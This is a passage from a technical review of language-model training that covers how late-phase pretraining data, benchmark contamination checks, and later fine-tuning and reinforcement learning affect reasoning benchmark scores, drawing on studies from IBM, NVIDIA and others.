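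In a more realistic test, they mixed rewritten MuSR questions into ordinary fine-tuning data at a rate of four per 10,000 examples for each original question. They estimate that equivalents of a given MBPP question occur naturally at this rate. After ten passes, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen questions than after clean fine-tuning, though for OLMo 3 part of the gap arose because the model fine-tuned on clean data got worse. All these experiments used fine-tuning, and the effect in a late phase of pretraining could be smaller or larger.

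### Tests that separate the causes

The simplest check is to test models on newly written problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) used new problems that people had written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on these than on GSM8K. Because the format is the same, such a test can reveal contamination but not familiarity with the format.

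Another approach is to alter known questions. Researchers have reordered, rephrased and replicated benchmark problems to detect leaks, according to *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026). GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, so a memorised answer does not help. When Ai2 averaged the weights of two late runs of its 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the averaged model scored 5 points higher on GSM-Symbolic than one run and 2 points higher than the other, so the benefit of averaging extends to altered problems. The test is less informative for models already trained on this kind of alteration, such as OLMo 2, whose late mixture contained GSM8K training problems with changed numbers.

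Droste and colleagues tested several models on familiar and less familiar benchmarks under the same settings. LBPP is a set of about 160 Python problems designed to avoid contamination. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano has the same architecture as Soofi S.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP | MATH in English | MATH in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 73.8 | 70.2 | 31.0 | 81.0 | 56.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 72.2 | 67.5 | 38.1 | 64.2 | 58.1 |
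| OLMo 3 32B | 63.0 | 62.8 | 32.1 | 54.0 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 67.1 | 65.8 | 32.4 | 82.4 | 76.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.2 | 66.7 | 22.4 | 73.7 | 65.6 |

Soofi S leads on both familiar code tests but not on LBPP. There, its 10.8-point HumanEval lead over OLMo 3 disappears, and it falls 7 points behind Nemotron 3 Nano. Lower scores on LBPP alone do not indicate contamination, because the LBPP problems may be harder. The change in ranking is stronger evidence, although each LBPP score has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

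On MATH, Soofi S scores 25 points lower in German than in English, despite having trained on an unusually large amount of German, while the other four models score 5 to 8 points lower. On grade-school problems, Soofi S does about equally well in both languages. Some of its English MATH score may therefore depend on familiarity with how English problems and solutions look. Faulty test settings are a less likely explanation, because the settings that ruined Soofi S's English MATH score also reduced Nemotron 3 Nano's to 5.6, and Nemotron's German score is normal. These scores are for finished models, so they do not show whether the late phase caused the gap.

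A third kind of test avoids answer formats altogether by measuring the loss on worked solutions. The developers of the Skywork models used it in 2023 to look for GSM8K contamination. They compared a model's average loss on the published test solutions with its loss on newly generated ones in the same style:

$$\Delta = L_{\text{test}} - L_{\text{new}}$$

If the model has not trained on the test, Δ should be close to zero. A clearly negative Δ means that the model predicts the published solutions better than equivalent new ones, which suggests that the test leaked into its training data. Li and colleagues cite the Skywork finding that some models appeared to have trained on GSM8K problems, although their developers had not said so.

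Loss on new solutions could also help compare late mixtures, because it changes smoothly and does not require a program to extract answers. But loss also depends on how a solution is written. Marin's model gave unfamiliar calculation tags such low probability that its GSM8K score collapsed, and the same tags would raise its loss on a correct solution. A fair test would need new problems with solutions written in several styles. A lower loss also does not guarantee more correct answers, since most tokens in a solution are ordinary words and a single wrong number can make the answer wrong.

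Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related control benchmark next to each main one, chosen so that the model scores well above chance on it. For a late phase rich in GSM8K-style problems, the control could be a set of new word problems with a different layout and solution style. If a data mixture raised the GSM8K score but not the control score, the developer would have good reason to attribute the gain to the format or a leak.

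## Whether the gains survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning teach some of the same things as a late phase of pretraining, such as how to lay out a worked solution. A late phase may therefore only bring forward a gain that would have come anyway. To test this, researchers have to give models with different pretraining data the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then compare them again.

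### Fine-tuning small models after a late phase

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* made this comparison with models of 70 to 410 million parameters, trained under a cosine schedule. The control trained on C4 web text for all 128 billion tokens. The others switched partway to C4 mixed with one other type of data: 20% code, 12% worked mathematics, 5% instruction tasks, 20% general questions and answers, or 20% better-filtered web text. Code entered after about 13 billion tokens, mathematics after 42 billion and the rest after 84 billion.

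The team then fine-tuned every model on four small datasets and measured the loss on held-out examples from each. It also measured the loss on C4 after fine-tuning to see how much general ability each model had forgotten. The table gives the largest model's results, averaged over five random seeds, for the late mixture with the lowest fine-tuning loss in each case.

| Fine-tuning data | Best late mixture | Loss on that data, control → late phase | Loss on C4, control → late phase |
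|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | code | 2.264 → 2.091 | 5.058 → 4.611 |
| GSM8K | mathematics | 0.956 → 0.918 | 4.937 → 5.038 |
| General instructions | code | 3.490 → 3.422 | 3.166 → 3.155 |
| Science questions | mathematics | 3.271 → 3.257 | 6.873 → 6.894 |

After fine-tuning, perplexity was still 16% lower for code and about 4% lower for GSM8K. Instruction tasks hardly helped on any of the four datasets. If models mostly learn the format of an answer from such data, this result is expected, because they also learn the format from fine-tuning. But the amount of data was small, about 2 billion tokens, and the study measured only loss.

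The late phase also reduced forgetting when its data was code. When the data was mathematics, the two smaller models forgot less after fine-tuning on GSM8K, but the largest forgot slightly more. The paper marks 5.038 as the best C4 loss in that comparison, although it is the highest of the six.

To explain which late data helps, the team compared how often each token occurs in the datasets. Gains were larger when a late mixture brought token frequencies closer to those of the fine-tuning data, with a correlation of 0.87 in the smallest model. Code gains most because it is least like web text.

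### Mixing, switching completely and starting early

The study also tested continued pretraining, in which the model stops training on web text and trains on only one subject. For the 160-million-parameter model, the loss on Python after fine-tuning was 2.382 for the control, 2.283 after a switch to pure code and 2.205 after the 20% mixture. Pure code also caused more forgetting than no code. The team concludes that the late phase should keep some general text, which is consistent with the argument for replay.

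The learning rate schedule is another possible explanation. The model that switched to pure code did so after 83 billion tokens and saw about 45 billion tokens of code, twice as many as the model trained on the mixture. But if the cosine schedule ended near zero, those tokens accounted for only about 7% of the summed learning rate, while the code in the mixture accounted for about 16%. For mathematics the figures are about 1% and 5%. The schedule would therefore have favoured the mixture.

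The same problem affects the finding that timing matters more than the share of code. With code fixed at 20%, the 160-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.205 when code entered after 12 billion tokens and 2.374 when it entered after 105 billion, barely better than the control. Starting earlier also meant training on five times as much code at a higher learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. By 105 billion tokens, the learning rate was so low that changing the share of code could make little difference. The 70-million-parameter model did best when code entered after 42 billion tokens, so more code at a higher learning rate did not always help.

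### Reasoning data throughout pretraining

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in the NVIDIA-led study *Front-Loading Reasoning*, asked whether a model that saw no reasoning data in pretraining can catch up later. They trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. The control used a general corpus that already contained mathematics and code. In the other three, questions with worked answers replaced 20% of the tokens throughout the run. The questions and answers came from a varied collection of 336 billion tokens, from a small set of 1.2 million long solutions by stronger models, or from both. The small set must have been repeated many times, since filling 200 billion tokens in one pass would take about 167,000 tokens from each example.

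All four models were then fine-tuned on the small set of long solutions. The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so the two columns of average scores are not comparable.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.70 | 29.92 |
| Small set of long solutions | 54.98 | 37.33 |
| Large, varied collection | 64.09 | 46.70 |
| Both | 64.07 | 50.95 |

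Adding the small set to the large one made no difference after pretraining but raised the score by 4 points after fine-tuning. Doubling the fine-tuning data raised the control to 34.01, below every model that had seen reasoning data earlier. Hu and colleagues found something similar when they doubled the fine-tuning stage of MiniCPM. Akter and colleagues report a gain of 7.4 points from doubling the control's fine-tuning data, but their starting figure of 26.62 appears to be an average over three fine-tuning sets. Measured from the 29.92 in the table, the gain is about 4 points.

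The team then applied reinforcement learning to the control and to the model that had seen both sets. The control averaged 37.92 and the other model averaged 56.66. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, they scored 12.29 and 45.21, respectively.

The study concludes that the advantage of early reasoning data widens at every stage. This is hard to judge from the averages because the tests changed between stages. Four tests were used at both the first and last stages, and their results are mixed.

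| Tests | Lead after pretraining | Lead after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and MATH-500 | 25.2 | 12.2 |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | 7.4 | 26.0 |

Later training halved the gap in mathematics. The gap in exam knowledge more than tripled, partly because the control's average on the two exam-knowledge tests fell from 47.1 to 38.9. The evaluation software also changed between stages, so some of that fall may not be real.

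No model in the study received reasoning data only near the end of pretraining, so the results show that the data is worth adding before fine-tuning but cannot show whether it should come early or late in pretraining. The catch-up test also did not match the number of reasoning tokens. It doubled a fine-tuning set, while the other models had received 200 billion reasoning tokens in pretraining.

### Reinforcement learning with and without a late phase

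In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) began by applying the same reinforcement learning to two base models with 3 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 improved across a range of mathematics tests, while Llama 3.2 gained little and got worse on GSM8K. Llama learned to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

The Llama model then went through a late training phase of 20 billion tokens before reinforcement learning. Mathematical web pages from a carefully refined collection, MegaMath-Web-Pro, led to large gains after reinforcement learning. A filtered part of FineMath led to marginal gains, and the repetition came back. The two late-trained models had scored almost the same before reinforcement learning.

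In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues at IBM (2026) tested the combination on a larger scale. They took seven finished base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters and gave each a late phase of about 27 billion tokens. They tried one mixture with mathematics, one with mathematics and code, and one with mathematics, code and science. Every mixture also contained educational web pages and some chat. The mathematics and code data combined ordinary documents with worked solutions, while the science data contained only worked solutions.

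The late phase alone raised the average score on three mathematics tests by 15 to 40 points, depending on the model. Much of this gain may come from a change in answer format. Mistral-7B went from 1.68 to 70.71 on MATH-500, and its median answer before the late phase was probably too short to show any working, like those of the models whose answer length IBM measured. The experiment did not include a control model trained on ordinary text in the late phase, or a model that received the late-phase solutions as fine-tuning data instead.

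Comparing two late data mixtures after identical reinforcement learning is more useful. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning that used only mathematics and code problems. The GPQA scores cover only the hardest part of that science test.

| Model | Late mixture | Mathematics average | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | mathematics, code | 44.99 → 53.19 | 19.02 → 35.52 |
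| Granite 3.3 8B | mathematics, code, science | 48.75 → 52.04 | 29.12 → 52.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | mathematics, code | 37.98 → 42.56 | 19.53 → 23.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | mathematics, code, science | 36.41 → 39.75 | 21.04 → 34.01 |
| Mistral 7B | mathematics, code | 29.28 → 48.60 | 15.99 → 29.12 |
| Mistral 7B | mathematics, code, science | 41.28 → 48.28 | 24.07 → 40.91 |

In Mistral, the mixture with science led by 12 points in mathematics before reinforcement learning and had no lead afterwards. Its smaller lead in Granite also disappeared. Its lead on GPQA grew in all three models, to between 11 and 17 points, even though the reinforcement learning contained no science. The NVIDIA scores follow the same pattern. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can fill gaps in a model's mathematics but gives it little chance to learn science.

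Runwal and colleagues credit the science data with 17 to 28 points on GPQA, but those figures match how much the models with science data gained during reinforcement learning. Models without it also gained, so the effect of the science data is the smaller gap between the two groups, 11 to 17 points. IBM Research's popular account, *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power*, reports a lead of 29 to 42 points over models that had only reinforcement learning, but in the paper those figures are the final average scores.

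### The problems chosen for reinforcement learning

Runwal and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to four base models. Granite finished about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 in code and 5 in science than it did with the late phase. Granite, Llama and Mistral stayed near zero on the AIME tests. Nemotron-H, which started out strongest of the four in mathematics, made moderate progress.

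This comparison probably overstates the gap. IBM chose the mathematics problems by having the late-trained Granite model try each one 16 times and keeping those it solved exactly once. For code and science, it kept problems the model had solved at least once. A base model would solve far fewer of these, and it gets no reward to learn from on problems it never solves. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produces real gains only if the tasks are difficult for the model but within its reach. It also reports that a late phase beat reinforcement learning alone for the same compute, which supports IBM's conclusion. IBM's test would have been fairer if the base models had trained on easier problems.

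IBM measured how far each stage moved the weights, relative to their size:

$$\delta = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}}\rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{old}}\rVert}$$

For Granite, δ was 0.175 for the late phase and 0.0003 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore leaves nearly all of the late phase's changes in place, which would help a gap persist. But small changes can have large effects. Llama's success rate on held-out MATH problems rose from 43.1% to 64.6% during reinforcement learning, so a developer can't tell from the size of δ which gains will last.

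The late phase also did some lasting damage. It used sequences of 8,192 tokens, and Granite's score on finding information in texts of 128,000 tokens fell from 59.09 to 6.46. The team averaged the late-trained weights with 15% of the original ones and trained for another 1,000 steps on long texts, which raised the score to 42.16.

### Base scores can pick the wrong recipe

Several results suggest that developers can't choose between late phases by testing base models, because later training doesn't always preserve their ranking. Wang and colleagues extended their late phase to 100 billion tokens and found that the checkpoints at 70 and 100 billion scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint was better after it.

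The problem is clearer in the full recipe, which trained on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, at a constant learning rate, then on 20 billion tokens with a cosine decay to a tenth of that rate. The decay stage had three versions, in which 30% of the mixture was long worked solutions, short ones or both. The 3-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 30.48 to 55.95 in the constant stage. After the decay, it was 56.10 with long solutions, 63.31 with short ones and 64.37 with both.

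After reinforcement learning, the version with long solutions was the best of the three and about equal to Qwen2.5. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it stayed slightly behind. A developer choosing among the 3-billion-parameter versions by GSM8K score would have picked the wrong one.

Long solutions also made later training unstable. In earlier tests, models trained on them produced longer and longer answers during reinforcement learning until their scores collapsed. Adding 1% instruction data helped for a while. A more detailed prompt and a length limit that rose in steps from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens finally stabilised training. So a late phase can look useless or harmful if the later training does not suit it.

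IBM found that the late phase lowered Nemotron-H's success rate on the held-out MATH problems from 66.6% to 61.6%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 83.0%. The late phase had replaced the model's short, direct answers with much longer ones, which improved its success rate only after reinforcement learning.

### Using a finished model to weight the late data

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ReMiT*, use later training to improve the late phase itself. Their method needs a model from the same family that has already been through reinforcement learning. At each token of the late data, they compare its loss with that of the model in training:

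$$d_t = L_\theta(x_t) - L_{\text{RL}}(x_t)$$

A large gap means that the finished model predicts the token much better. Many such tokens mark a step in an argument, such as "Therefore", or the place where a final answer goes. The method gives each token a weight in the loss:

$$w_t = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-(d_t-\bar d)}},\;0.8,\;1.2\right)$$

Here d̄ is the average gap over the sequence, and "clip" keeps the weight between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token's loss is 1.5 for the model in training and 0.9 for the finished model, its gap is 0.6. If the average gap is 0.4, that token's weight is 1.10. A token whose gap equals the average has a weight of 1, and one whose gap is more than about 0.4 above the average has the maximum weight of 1.2.

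Huang and colleagues tested this on three small models, training each on 50 billion tokens of its official late-phase data. Ordinary training used the same data and learning rates, so the gains below come from the weights.

| Model | Average of 10 tests, ordinary → weighted | GSM8K, ordinary → weighted |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 22.35 → 27.56 | 48.14 → 61.64 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.13 → 42.97 | 64.22 → 63.76 |
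| Youtu-LLM 2B | 36.80 → 38.58 | 49.51 → 52.69 |

The large gain on word problems appears only in the smallest model. The team reports that a lead of over 2 points remained after supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning. Scores rose again when the team used the improved model to guide a second late phase.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate the finished model's full probabilities, also gave high scores after the late phase, but that advantage faded in later training. The team believes the model had copied the finished model's output too closely to adapt further. With the gentler weights, the model still learns to predict the text itself. Both methods require a developer to complete one full round of training before either can improve the next.

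### Early or late

The studies seem to give opposite advice on timing. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* recommends starting the late phase earlier than most developers do, and Akter and colleagues recommend including reasoning data from the first step of pretraining. IBM, however, tried the same late phase at three points in the pretraining of a 3-billion-parameter Granite model and got the best scores at the last point, after the model had learned to handle long texts. The MATH-500 score was 77.44 at that point, compared with 65.88 and 61.70 at the two earlier points.

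"Early" means something different in each of these experiments. In the small-model study, an earlier start meant a longer late phase with more code and a higher learning rate. In NVIDIA's experiment, it meant training on the data before fine-tuning. In the IBM test, the late phase stayed the same length, but models that entered it earlier had received less pretraining. Runwal and colleagues acknowledge that the model from the last starting point may simply have been stronger.

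IBM's GPQA scores are also too uncertain to rank the starting points. The paper gives two sets of results for what appears to be the same late-trained Granite model. The averages on general tests are identical, but the GPQA score is 25.93 in one set and 34.34 in the other, a gap as large as the differences between starting points.

The learning rate probably explains more of the disagreement than scale does. The small models were trained on at least several hundred tokens per parameter under a cosine schedule, which leaves late data little influence. Wang and colleagues instead kept the rate constant for the first 200 billion tokens of their late phase. If the rate stays high until curated data arrives, the argument for introducing that data early is much weaker.

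The type of data also matters. Akter and colleagues had a varied collection large enough to fill a fifth of the run without repeating, and developers gain little by saving plentiful data for the end. Some developers take a middle course. According to Mo and colleagues, Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE trained on 9.6 trillion general tokens, then on 3 trillion that included science, code and synthetic worked solutions, and kept only the last 0.4 trillion for annealing.

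None of the five studies moved a fixed set of tokens to different points in pretraining and then applied the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The gains that survived came from different data or, in *ReMiT*, from different weights on the same data. Late placement added 7 to 10 points on GSM8K in the experiments of Feng and colleagues, but GSM8K tests mathematics, and the IBM and NVIDIA scores suggest that post-training closes gaps most readily there. Adding one trillion-token run to NVIDIA's experiment, with all 200 billion reasoning tokens in the last fifth of pretraining, could test whether gains from late placement survive.
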